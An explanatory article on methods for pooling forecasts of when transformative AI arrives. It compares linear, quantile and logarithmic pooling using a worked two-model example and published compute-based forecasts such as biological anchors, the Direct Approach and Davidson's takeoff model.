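# Linear and logarithmic pooling of AI arrival-date forecasts

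## Arrival-date distributions and the ways to combine them

Forecast pooling means merging several probability forecasts of the same quantity into one. Researchers have pooled forecasts of inflation, electricity prices, wave heights and Covid deaths, all of which *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) mentions. Here the quantity is the year transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Several models estimate that year from how much computing power such a system needs and when developers will be able to afford it. Their estimates can differ by decades. Combining them into a single forecast requires choosing both weights for the models and a pooling rule, and the choice of rule alone can shift the result by years.

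### The vocabulary

An arrival-date distribution assigns a probability to each possible arrival date, and it may leave some probability for "never". For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance that the event happens by 2035, 50% by 2045, 70% by 2070, and 80% that it ever happens, which leaves 20% for "never".

The cumulative probability is the probability that the event has happened by a given date, so a forecast with a median of 2045 has a cumulative probability of 50% at 2045. It cannot fall as the date moves later, because an event that has happened by 2045 has also happened by 2046. The density is the rate at which the cumulative probability rises. If the cumulative probability rises from 50% to 52% over one year, the density in that year is about 2% per year. Adding up the density to a given date gives the cumulative probability at that date, so both describe the same forecast.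 On a graph, the cumulative probability is a rising curve and the density has one or more humps.

The median is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, which is 2045 in this forecast. The 10th percentile, where it reaches 10%, is 2035. The forecast has no 90th percentile because its cumulative probability stops at 80%. The remaining 20% is the never mass, the probability that a forecast assigns to the event never happening.

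The odds for a probability p are p / (1 − p). A probability of 80% gives odds of 4, 50% gives odds of 1, and 20% gives odds of 0.25. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is about 1.39, 0 and −1.39 for the same three probabilities. The same rise in probability adds more to the log-odds near certainty. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70.

Log-odds are useful because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, use this to describe a judge who must decide whether a stream of samples comes from a human or a machine. The judge starts at even odds, which is a log-odds of 0. Each sample raises or lowers the log-odds a little, and the judge stops on reaching 99% confidence either way. At 99%, the odds are 0.99/0.01 = 99, and the log-odds are ln 99 ≈ 4.6.

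### How a compute requirement becomes a date

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). These models rely on compute because it is easier to count than data or ideas. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, describes compute as a measurable proxy for the vaguer question of when transformative AI will come.

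Suppose that training would take 10³² FLOP with today's algorithms, that the largest run anyone can afford today is 10²⁶ FLOP, and that effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) grows tenfold every two years. Effective compute must then grow by six factors of ten, which puts the arrival date 12 years away. If training would take 10³⁶ FLOP, the date is 20 years away. Uncertainty about the requirement therefore makes the date uncertain, and uncertainty about the growth rate widens the range of dates further.

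Biological anchors is the oldest of the three models discussed here. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out six hypotheses about how much compute a transformative model would need with the algorithms of 2020. The smallest requirement is the compute of a human brain over a lifetime of learning (5% of the weight), and the largest is the compute of all animal brains over evolutionary history (10%). The other four are three hypotheses about neural networks trained on tasks with short, medium or long horizons (20%, 30% and 15%) and one based on the size of the human genome (10%). Cotra also excluded requirements so small that companies could already have met them. A projection of algorithmic progress, hardware prices and spending then gives the year in which the requirement becomes affordable. The remaining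 10% of the weight covers requirements larger than any of the six. Cotra assumed that in this case transformative AI does not arrive this century, so "never" in her model means "not by 2100". Her combined requirement is a weighted average of several distributions over FLOP instead of dates, so the model already uses a pooling rule internally.

The Direct Approach starts from language models, not brains. Barnett and Besiroglu used a scaling law, an empirical formula for how a language model's prediction error falls as its size and training data grow. From the remaining error they calculated how much text a judge would have to read before reliably telling the model's output from a human expert's. If that amount is longer than a scientific paper, they reasoned, the model can do the work that goes into one. Human judges need more text than an ideal judge would, so they added a "slowdown" factor,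 whose size they had to guess. Because a system might automate science without imitating scientists this well, the result is a soft upper bound on the compute required. Each simulation run in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* draws a compute requirement and paths for investment, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic progress, then multiplies the three paths together year by year. AI arrives in the first year that the product exceeds the requirement. The cumulative probability at a date is the share of runs in which AI has arrived by then.

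Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, also forecasts when AI will meet a training requirement. He multiplies software quality, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute in the largest training run. In biological anchors, algorithms and hardware improve at steady exponential rates. Davidson instead made their growth depend on research spending, as he explains in the shorter post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, and added AI systems that take over part of the research before AI can do everything. His best guess was that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to perform 20% of them. While training runs cross that gap, AI does more of the work on chips and algorithms, which shortens the remaining wait. As in biological anchors, the distribution comes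 from many simulation runs with varied inputs. Because Davidson used the same distribution of training requirements as biological anchors, the two forecasts are far from independent, even though his median was ten years earlier (2043 against 2053).

All three models date from 2020 to 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* said in early 2026 that a date centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". *Takeoff speeds update*, a later re-run of Davidson's model, raises the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year and adds estimates of how much AI research current systems can automate. It gives full automation around 2030. The older forecasts remain useful for studying pooling because their published workings are so detailed, but pooling their original dates would produce an outdated forecast.

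### One distribution out of several

Pooling takes several arrival-date distributions, with a weight for each, and returns one distribution. The weights are non-negative, add up to 1, and express how much the analyst trusts each model. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, suggests that when different approaches to forecasting AI timelines disagree, each should be treated as a probability distribution and combined with the others. There are several ways to combine them, so two analysts who agree on the models and the weights can still get different medians.

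The forecasts can be drawn as curves of cumulative probability on one chart, with dates on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis. Taylor and Meng call the two obvious ways to average the curves vertical and horizontal combining.

Vertical averaging, or linear pooling, averages the probabilities that different forecasts assign to arrival by a given date. If one model gives a 90% chance of arrival by 2050 and another gives 50%, the equal-weight average is 70%.

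Horizontal averaging averages the dates at which the models reach a given cumulative probability. These dates are called quantiles, so the method is also known as quantile averaging. If one model reaches 50% in 2035 and the other in 2055, the pooled forecast reaches 50% in 2045. The method requires every model to have exactly one date for each probability. Taylor and Meng point out that this fails wherever a cumulative curve is flat. A curve is flat, for example, once it levels off at 80% because the model gives a 20% chance that AI never arrives.

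Multiplicative averaging replaces the ordinary mean with the geometric mean, which for two equally weighted numbers is the square root of their product. The density log pool takes the geometric mean of the densities, then rescales the result so that the whole distribution adds up to 1. If one model has a density of 4% per year and the other 1%, the geometric mean is 2% before rescaling. The odds pool takes the geometric mean of the odds at each date. If the two models give a 90% and a 50% probability of arrival by a given date, the odds are 9 and 1 and their geometric mean is 3, which is a probability of 75%. Averaging the probabilities gives 70%.

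The direction of averaging changes the shape of the result as well as its numbers. Taylor and Meng illustrate this with two normal distributions (bell curves) centred on −0.15 and 0.15, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging them vertically gives a density with two humps, while averaging them horizontally gives another bell curve midway between the originals. Neither result is a mistake. An analyst who thinks one of the models is right but doesn't know which should end up with two humps. The single hump looks more like a compromise, and it peaks at a value that is fairly unlikely under both original forecasts.

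Multiplying the distributions is appropriate when each model carries separate evidence about the same date. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a forum discussion of one review of Cotra's report, contains the standard Bayesian result that two normal distributions for the same parameter combine into a third, whose mean is the average of their means, weighted by precision (the inverse of variance). The narrower forecast therefore has more influence on the result. Whether that is desirable depends on whether its narrowness is justified, which cannot be assumed for compute models, whose authors had to guess several of the inputs.

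### The two-model example

To compare these rules, the two-model example uses inputs simple enough to check by hand. It has a fast model and a slow model, each with a weight of one half. Both are normal distributions over the number of years from the forecast date. The fast model has a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 3, and the slow model has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10. Each model's median equals its mean, and about two thirds of its probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean, which is years 7 to 13 for the fast model and years 20 to 40 for the slow one.

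The 10th and 90th percentiles of a normal distribution are about 1.28 standard deviations below and above the mean. That puts them at years 6.2 and 13.8 for the fast model, and years 17.2 and 42.8 for the slow model. The slow model's 10th percentile is later than the fast model's 90th, so the disagreement is serious.

| Years from forecast date | Cumulative probability, fast | Cumulative probability, slow | Density per year, fast | Density per year, slow |
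|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 13.3% | 0.5% |
| 15 | 95.2% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 99.96% | 15.9% | 0.05% | 2.4% |
| 30 | over 99.99% | 50.0% | almost 0 | 4.0% |
| 40 | over 99.99% | 84.1% | almost 0 | 2.4% |

A normal distribution has no lower limit, so each model gives some probability to an arrival before the forecast date. This is 0.04% for the fast model and 0.13% for the slow one, small enough to ignore. Neither model gives any probability to AI never arriving. Real compute forecasts have long tails towards late dates and often a sizeable chance of no arrival before the model's end date. The example leaves these features out so that any change in the result comes from the pooling rule.

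The two models deliberately differ in width as well as in centre, because some pooling rules give more weight to a narrow forecast and others do not. By year 20, the fast model's odds that the event has happened are about 2,300 to 1 in favour, and the slow model's are about 5 to 1 against.

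## Making the compute models' forecasts comparable

The fast and slow models in the two-model example are easy to pool because each is a complete distribution for the same event. The published compute forecasts are harder to pool because they use different milestones, one starts from an upper bound on the compute needed, and readers can usually find only a few percentages and years for each. Pooling them without accounting for these problems still produces a curve, but the curve doesn't give the probability of any particular event.

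### The event behind the date

Cotra and Epoch AI forecast transformative AI. Davidson forecast AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he defined in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* as AI that can readily perform 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. In the Direct Approach, an AI can count as transformative before anyone has deployed it widely. AGI would presumably qualify as soon as it existed, and a less capable system might qualify earlier. So a forecaster who uses the same beliefs about compute for both should date AGI no earlier than transformative AI.

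*Monte Carlo analysis*, the results page of Davidson's interactive model, gives a median date of 2038 for AI that can automate 20% of the economy's tasks and 2043 for AI that can automate all of them. These dates come from 10,000 samples of the model's inputs, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Pooling one model's date for partial automation with another's for full automation therefore introduces a mismatch of about five years under either pooling rule. The gap varies a lot between runs, with a median of 2.9 years and a mean of 5.1, so an analyst who has the individual runs should convert each one separately instead of adding five years to all of them.

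Without the runs, the analyst has to guess a distribution for the lag and add it to the date. Suppose the fast model in the two-model example forecasts a milestone that comes before the target event, and the lag between them has a mean of 3 years and a standard deviation of 2 years, independent of when the milestone happens. Adding the lag moves the forecast's mean from 10 years to 13 and raises its standard deviation from 3 years to √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6 years.

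Forecasts of "transformative AI" may refer to different events. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, put some of the forecasts from its 2022 tournament into Epoch's Direct Approach model. With inputs from the superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy on past questions, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the institute asked the superforecasters directly, they gave 3.75%. For the experts, the two figures were 65% and 16%. The direct question defined transformative AI as a year in which world GDP exceeds 115% of its previous peak, and AI able to automate science might exist for years before the economy grew that fast. But some of the forecasters may have distrusted the model, and these figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

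Newer forecasts use milestones that are even further from Cotra's. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts the date of an "Automated Coder", when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) concerns research inside AI companies, and in its model AI approaches full automation of that research without ever reaching it. Treating it as a forecast of 100% automation would mean assigning zero probability to every date, purely because of a simplifying assumption. A multiplicative pool would then also assign zero to every date, whatever the other forecasts were.

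### Requirements and upper bounds

A forecast can also cover the right event but give an upper bound instead of an estimate. Biological anchors gives a distribution for how much compute a transformative model needs, while Barnett and Besiroglu gave one for a soft upper bound on that amount. Barnett wrote in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* that the method does not describe how developers will train such models. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, a 2024 explanation of the method, also treats the result as an upper bound because an AI could transform society by a route other than science.

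If the true requirement is no larger than the bound, developers can afford it at least as early as they can afford the bound. The probability of arrival by any date is then at least as high as the Direct Approach gives. Suppose the curve built from the bound gives 40% by 2050 and another model, which estimates the requirement itself, gives 60%. The pooled probability should be at least their average, 50%. Pooling the bound as an ordinary forecast will therefore give dates that are too late.

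The bound is "soft" because its assumptions could fail. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, described the output as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on scaling laws continuing as they have. If the laws broke down at larger scales, the true requirement could exceed the bound.

To deal with this, Epoch AI now shrinks each requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the largest training run when it built the model, to 5/7 of its size on a logarithmic scale. A requirement of 10³² FLOP is 7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above 10²⁵, so it becomes 10³⁰, and a requirement of 10³⁹ becomes 10³⁵. If effective compute grows tenfold every two years, as in the earlier example, these changes bring the arrival date forward by 4 and 8 years. Epoch chose a modest correction because it believes the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders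 of magnitude too high. The adjusted forecast is a central estimate that an analyst can pool with the others, although its centre now depends on that judgement.

Epoch made this change on 31 July 2023 and several more afterwards, so the Direct Approach's forecast depends on the version, which an analyst has to name along with the model. Hadshar's default run has a median of 2036. Convergence Analysis got 2033 from the interactive model in May 2024, and Epoch's page now gives 2029. A separate notebook with different settings gives 2054, or 2044 after a correction to the scaling law.

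Hadshar's run probably includes the 5/7 adjustment. Its listed ranges for spending growth (34% to 91% a year) and algorithmic progress (0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year) match the defaults Epoch used between 31 July and 20 October 2023. But another table in the same post lists an older range for algorithmic progress beside the same median, so the match isn't conclusive.

Until January 2024, Epoch's charts showed the distribution conditional on transformative AI arriving by 2100, so the curve rose to 100% at that date. Hadshar's run gives 70% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, so a conditional chart would show 0.70/0.80 = 87.5% for 2050. Anyone copying a curve from such a chart has to multiply it by the probability of arrival by 2100 before pooling it with other forecasts.

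### From a few points to a whole curve

Pooling needs a probability at every date, but summaries usually give only about three. A review of AI forecasts by Epoch AI, with figures mostly from 2022, filled the gaps for ten forecasts by fitting each with a gamma distribution, a type of curve often used for waiting times. The curve's shape parameter controls how quickly probability builds up at the start, and its scale parameter stretches the curve over more or fewer years. The fitting procedure adjusts both until the cumulative probability is as close as possible to the known points.

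A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can generally pass exactly through two published points but not three. Epoch's review gives Cotra's biological anchors forecast as 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Counting time from 2020, the gamma curve through the last two points gives about 22% by 2030, nearly three times the published figure. The curve through the first two gives about 94% by 2100 instead of 78%. Cotra's forecast rises quickly through the 2030s and 2040s and then levels off, and no gamma curve does both to the same degree.

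The review also covers a forecast by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. He gave more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch fitted a curve to only the last two numbers, and it reaches 10% in 2024 and 24% by 2030. This is consistent with Karnofsky's "more than 10%" by 2036, but someone who believed the curve would probably have given a higher figure. Epoch warned that the fits have "an important subjective component" and would miss some of what the forecasters believed.

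A gamma curve also always reaches 100% eventually, so it spreads any probability a model leaves after 2100 over later centuries, even if the author meant that AI might never arrive. This is partly why the 90th percentile of Epoch's pooled forecast from five models is the year 3022.

How much a poor fit matters depends on the pooling rule. Two curves through the same published points can't differ much close to those points, so averaging cumulative probabilities is fairly safe there. The density log pool uses the curve's slope, which the points barely constrain. For example, joining the biological anchors figures with straight lines gives a density of about 1.95% per year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.62% per year afterwards. The sudden drop in 2050 comes from the straight lines and has nothing to do with AI. The best solution is to use the simulation runs themselves instead of fitting a curve.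 Epoch has published code for the Direct Approach, and Davidson's model can generate as many runs as the analyst wants.

### The published inputs

The table collects the three forecasts as published. A value marked (i) is a straight-line interpolation between the nearest published points.

| Model, event and date | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Source |
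|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, transformative AI (2020) | 8% | 47% | 59% (i) | 78% | 2031 | 2052 | after 2100 | Epoch AI |
| Direct Approach default run, transformative AI (2023) | not given | 70% | 76% | 80% | not given | 2036 | after 2100 | Hadshar |
| Compute-centric model, AGI (2023) | 13% (i) | 57% (i) | 79% (i) | 89% | 2029 | 2043 | 2100 or later | *Monte Carlo analysis* |

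Epoch's review mixes published and interpolated figures, so the percentile dates for biological anchors may not be Cotra's own. Other sources put her median at 2050 or 2053. The Direct Approach row averages five runs because each run draws new random samples. Its curve reaches only 80% by 2100, so its 90th percentile must fall later. The 89% for the compute-centric model is the chance of full economic automation before 2100, which in that model arrives at almost the same time as AGI. The model's other interpolated values come from the published percentiles of 20% by 2032, 50% by 2043 and 80% by 2071.

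Of the three models, the Direct Approach gives the highest probability of arrival by 2050, but the compute-centric model gives the highest by 2100, by nine percentage points. The Direct Approach has the earliest median, but its probability rises by only 10 points between 2050 and 2100. Pooling only the medians would not capture this change in ranking.

### How old the inputs are

These forecasts reflect beliefs held between 2020 and 2023, and Cotra was the first to revise hers. Her 2022 update gave 15% by 2030, a median around 2040 and 60% by 2050. According to Epoch's review, she had become more confident that scaling up deep learning would be enough, but she had also loosened her definition of transformative. Her median therefore moved from about 2050 to about 2040 partly because she was forecasting a different event. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026),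 she wrote that the software engineering forecasts she had made in January 2026 already felt much too conservative a month later.

Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error in biological anchors to its estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but later data from Epoch put the growth at 10.7-fold. Physical compute grew 3.6-fold, and better algorithms multiplied that by 3.0. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, based mainly on a study of how quickly the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen. Progress on such an old, easy task was a poor guide to progress at the frontier, and Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

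Crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. This calculation leaves out any slowdown as budgets run out, but it explains why a forecast with sensible requirements could still be a decade or more late.

*Takeoff speeds update* tested new inputs to Davidson's model one at a time. The newer growth rates alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Assuming instead that AI systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks cut the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2×10³² FLOP and moved the date to 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028, with scenarios ranging from 2026 to 2035. The author calls the 2.5% estimate hard to ground empirically, so the second change deserves less trust than the first.

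The successors to these models have partly replaced the brain as a yardstick. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents its model as a successor to biological anchors and Davidson's model, but it uses METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete about half the time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and the group shortened its timelines slightly again in a later update. These dates can't simply replace the medians in the table, because an Automated Coder is an earlier milestone than AGI. METR's model, which forecasts about 2032 using deliberately conservative assumptions, has the same problem.

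### Pooling inputs and pooling dates

Since a single bad input can spoil several forecasts, an analyst may prefer to combine the models' inputs before calculating any dates. The analyst would build one distribution for the compute requirement and one projection of affordable compute, then run a single model. Alternatively, the analyst can run each model separately and pool the resulting dates.

The two methods can give different answers even with equal weights and simple averaging. Suppose the largest affordable training run today is 10²⁶ FLOP. In model A, AI requires 10³⁰ FLOP and effective compute grows tenfold every year, so AI arrives in 4 years. In model B, AI requires 10³⁶ FLOP and effective compute grows tenfold every two years, so AI arrives in 20 years. Pooling the dates puts half the probability on year 4 and half on year 20.

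Pooling the inputs separately allows new combinations. A's requirement with B's growth gives 8 years, and B's requirement with A's growth gives 10. If the analyst draws requirement and growth independently, each of the four dates gets a quarter of the probability. Pooling dates gives a 50% chance of arrival by year 5 and still 50% by year 10, while pooling inputs gives 25% by year 5 and 75% by year 10.

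The two methods agree if both models use the same projection. With tenfold annual growth in both, the dates are 4 and 10 years away, and either method gives each a probability of one half. Under linear pooling, the methods also agree when the shared projection is uncertain, provided that it doesn't depend on the requirement, and when the models share a requirement and the analyst pools their projections whole. An analyst can always make the methods agree by keeping each model's requirement paired with its projection.

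The other pooling rules need further assumptions to give the same result before and after requirements are converted to dates. The density log pool and the odds pool generally need the projection to be a single known path, so that the conversion only relabels the horizontal axis. Quantile averaging also needs a constant growth rate. For example, if compute grows tenfold a year and reaches 10³⁰ FLOP in 4 years and 10³⁶ in 10, averaging the exponents gives 10³³ FLOP, which is reached in 7 years, the average of the two dates. If growth slows over time, the average of the dates is later than the date for the average exponent.

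Hadshar's experiment kept the compute requirement the same and varied only current spending, spending growth and algorithmic progress. Epoch's inputs gave a median arrival date of 2036, the experts' 2052 and the superforecasters' 2065. Spending growth mattered most. Epoch's range was 34% to 91% a year, and the superforecasters' was 6% to 11%. The three runs gave probabilities of 70%, 49% and 38% for arrival by 2050, so an equal-weight average is 52%. Choosing one group's complete set of inputs at random for each simulation would give the same result. Drawing each input separately would also produce simulations that combine Epoch's rapid spending growth with the superforecasters' slow algorithmic progress, a combination neither group forecast.

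Such mixtures are less sensible when the inputs are related. Investors may spend more because algorithms are improving quickly, in which case independent draws produce too many mixed futures. But if the groups disagreed about spending and algorithms for unrelated reasons, the mixed futures are reasonable, and pooling only the dates would leave them out.

Pooling inputs lets the analyst correct a shared mistake once, as with algorithmic progress, and avoid counting the requirement distribution that Davidson took from biological anchors as independent evidence. The upper-bound problem is also easier to handle in FLOP than in years.

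Davidson's model makes input pooling harder. With its research feedback, the growth of affordable compute depends on how much compute full automation needs, so there is no separate projection to extract and average. The analyst can still pool the distributions for the compute requirement and rerun Davidson's model with the result. Epoch's website for the model already includes an "aggressive" analysis that changes only the requirement distribution.

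## Averaging cumulative probabilities: the linear pool

The linear pool averages the models' cumulative probabilities at each date. If n models have cumulative probabilities F₁(t) to Fₙ(t) at date t, and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the pooled cumulative probability is

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t)

The density is the slope of the cumulative curve, and the slope of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the slopes. The pooled density therefore uses the same weights:

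f(t) = w₁f₁(t) + w₂f₂(t) + … + wₙfₙ(t)

An analyst can average cumulative probabilities or densities and get the same forecast, as Schulz and Lerch (2022) note in *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*. The rule also works for survival curves, which give the probability that an event has not happened yet, and *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies it to them. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) point out in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that a nonlinear formula changes when an analyst moves from cumulative probabilities to densities. Multiplicative averaging therefore needs separate rules for densities and odds.

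### The pool as a mixture

Suppose exactly one of the models is right and each model's weight is the probability that it is the right one. The probability of arrival by 2050 is then the chance that model 1 is right times its probability of arrival by 2050, plus the same product for model 2, and so on. This sum is the linear pool, and statisticians call the resulting distribution a mixture.

This reading gives a simple way to simulate the pool. In the two-model example, an analyst can toss a coin to choose a model, draw an arrival date from it, and repeat this 10,000 times. About 5,000 dates will come from each model, and the median of all the dates estimates the pooled median. An analyst who already has simulation runs from two compute models can merge equal numbers of runs from each.

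The weights can also come from data. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) treats Bayesian model averaging as a form of linear pooling. In this method, each model starts with a prior probability of being the true one. The analyst multiplies this prior by the probability of the observed data under that model, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two models start with equal priors and the data were twice as probable under the first, the weights become 2/3 and 1/3.

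The method assumes that one of the models in the set is true, which may not hold for rival compute models. As data accumulate, almost all the weight goes to one model even if every model is wrong, so a model with a weight near 1 may only be the least wrong. Arrival-date forecasts have little data to learn from, so the weights are mostly judgement.

### The two-model example, step by step

With equal weights, the pool reaches 10% when the fast and slow models' cumulative probabilities add up to 20%. By year 7 they are 15.9% and 1.1%, which average 8.5%. By year 8 they are 25.2% and 1.4%, which average 13.3%, so the pool's 10th percentile is about 7.3 years.

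The pooled median, found the same way, is about 14.6 years, since the average is 48.2% by year 14 and 51.0% by year 15. At the pooled 90th percentile, the fast model's cumulative probability is already practically 100%, so the slow model's must be 80% for the average to be 90%. The slow model reaches 80% at 0.84 standard deviations above its mean, or 30 + 8.4 = 38.4 years.

| Years from forecast date | Pooled cumulative probability | Pooled density per year |
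|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 26.1% | 6.9% |
| 15 | 51.0% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 57.9% | 1.2% |
| 30 | 75.0% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 92.1% | 1.2% |

The density has two humps. It peaks at 6.9% per year around year 10, falls to about 1.15% around year 18.5, and rises to 2.0% at year 30. The second hump is lower and wider because the slow model spreads its half of the probability over more years. A pool of two normal distributions with equal weights and equal standard deviations has two humps only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

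The pooled median always lies between the earliest and latest of the models' medians. At any date before all of them, every cumulative probability is below 50%, so their average is too. Within that range, the median can be very sensitive to the weights. Raising the fast model's weight from 50% to 60% moves the median from 14.6 years to 12.6, while lowering it to 40% moves the median to 20.3. The second change is almost three times as large because the median has to cross the stretch between the humps, where each extra year adds little probability. The mean moves by two years in either case. When a pool of strongly disagreeing models has a median between the humps, it helps to know the median under slightly different weights as well.

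### Where the wide tails come from

The mean of a linear pool is the weighted average of the models' means, here (10 + 30)/2 = 20 years. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) takes one more step. The average of T² under model i is σᵢ² + μᵢ², where T is the arrival date, μᵢ the model's mean and σᵢ its standard deviation. Averaging this over the models and subtracting the square of the pooled mean μ leaves

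variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The first sum is the average of the models' variances. The second is the variance of their means, which measures how far apart they are. In the example:

- The average variance is (3² + 10²)/2 = 54.5.
- The variance of the means is (10² + 10²)/2 = 100, because each model's mean is 10 years from 20.
- The pooled variance is 154.5, and the standard deviation is about 12.4 years.

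The pool is therefore wider than either model, and nearly two thirds of its variance comes from the difference between the models' means. If both models had a mean of 20, the pool's standard deviation would be √54.5 ≈ 7.4 years.

A bell curve with this mean and standard deviation approximates the pool poorly. Its 10th and 90th percentiles are 4.1 and 35.9 years, whereas the pool's are 7.3 and 38.4. The mean is also a poor guide to when AI is likely to arrive, because year 20 is close to the low point between the humps.

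A single model can keep the pool's late tail thick. The slow model gives a 15.9% chance of arrival after year 40 and the fast model gives almost none, so the pool gives 7.9%. In general, the pooled probability of a late arrival is at least any one model's weight times that model's probability.

### Reading off any interval of years

The linear pool has the property called marginalisation. Let E be any set of dates, such as the 2040s. Pooling each date and then adding up over E gives the left side below, and adding up within each model and then pooling gives the right side:

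Σ over t in E of [Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ(t)] = Σᵢ wᵢ [Σ over t in E of fᵢ(t)]

The two sides are equal because the order of addition doesn't matter.

In the example, the fast model gives a 50.0% probability of arrival in years 10 to 20 and the slow model gives 13.6%, which average 31.8%. The pooled cumulative curve rises by the same amount over those years, from 26.1% to 57.9%. An analyst who works in decades and one who works in months will therefore get the same pooled probability for the same period.

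The linear pool is especially useful when a source publishes only a few percentages, because the analyst doesn't need to fit curves. The inputs collected earlier, which date from 2020 to 2023, give 47% (biological anchors), 70% (Direct Approach) and about 57% (compute-centric model) by 2050, and 78%, 80% and 89% by 2100. The equal-weight pool is 58% by 2050 and about 82% by 2100. The pooled probability of arrival between the two dates is about 24%, which is also the average of the three models' probabilities for that period (31%, 10% and 32%). These figures still mix transformative AI with AGI, and no pooling rule can fix that.

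Pennock and Wellman (1999), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, cite a 1984 result by the statistician Christian Genest that only the linear pool combines marginalisation with unanimity, the requirement that the pool agree with the models whenever they all agree. The core of the argument can be shown with two models that give probabilities p₁ and p₂ to one set of dates, and q₁ and q₂ to another set that doesn't overlap with it. Under marginalisation, the pooled probability of an event depends only on the models' probabilities for that event, through some function g. Since the pooled probabilities of the two sets must add up, g(p₁ + q₁, p₂ + q₂) = g(p₁, p₂) + g(q₁, q₂). The only non-negative functions that satisfy this have the form g = a·p₁ + b·p₂, with a and b not negative. Unanimity then requires a + b = 1.

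The linear pool is not externally Bayesian. After new evidence, updating each model and pooling again with the old weights generally gives a different answer from updating the pool itself. Under the mixture reading, updating the pool is right, because evidence that favours one model should also raise its weight. Genest also showed that no rule can combine external Bayesianity with the property above and unanimity, unless it copies one model.

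The pool can also lose independence that all the models assume. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, two forecasters both consider two events independent. The first gives each a 50% chance, and the second gives them 80% and 60%. Their equal-weight pool gives the events 65% and 55%, and the chance of both is 36.5%, slightly more than the 35.75% that independence would require. When the pool is read as a mixture, the difference arises because the second forecaster looks more likely to be right if the first event happens, and that forecaster also gave the second event a higher chance. Similarly, pooling two compute models that each treat the compute requirement and its growth rate as independent usually links them.

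### Why a pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide

A forecaster is calibrated if outcomes fall below the forecasts' 10th percentiles 10% of the time, below their medians half the time, and so on. Gneiting and Ranjan proved that a linear pool of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. Its intervals are too wide, which makes it overdispersed, or underconfident. In 2010, Ranjan and Gneiting had found the same for forecasts of a single yes-or-no event, where the pooled probability is too close to the middle.

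The proof evaluates each forecast's cumulative curve at the date the event happens. For a calibrated forecast, this value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance over many forecasts is 1/12. The pool's value is the weighted average of the models' values. When those values are not perfectly correlated, averaging reduces the variance, so the pool's values cluster toward the middle and outcomes fall in its tails too rarely.

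Suppose an arrival date is 20 + A + B years away, where A depends on the compute requirement and B on growth. A and B are independent, each normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 5 years. One model uses A and forecasts a normal distribution around 20 + A. The other uses B and forecasts one around 20 + B. Both forecasts have a standard deviation of 5 years, and both are calibrated. The first model's cumulative probability at the true date depends only on B, and the second's only on A, so the two are independent and each is uniform between 0 and 1. The true date falls below the equal-weight pool's 10th percentile only when they add up to less than 0.2, which has a probability of 0.2²/2 = 2%. The upper tail is the same. The pool's 80% interval therefore contains the date 96% of the time, although someone who knew both A and B would know the date exactly.

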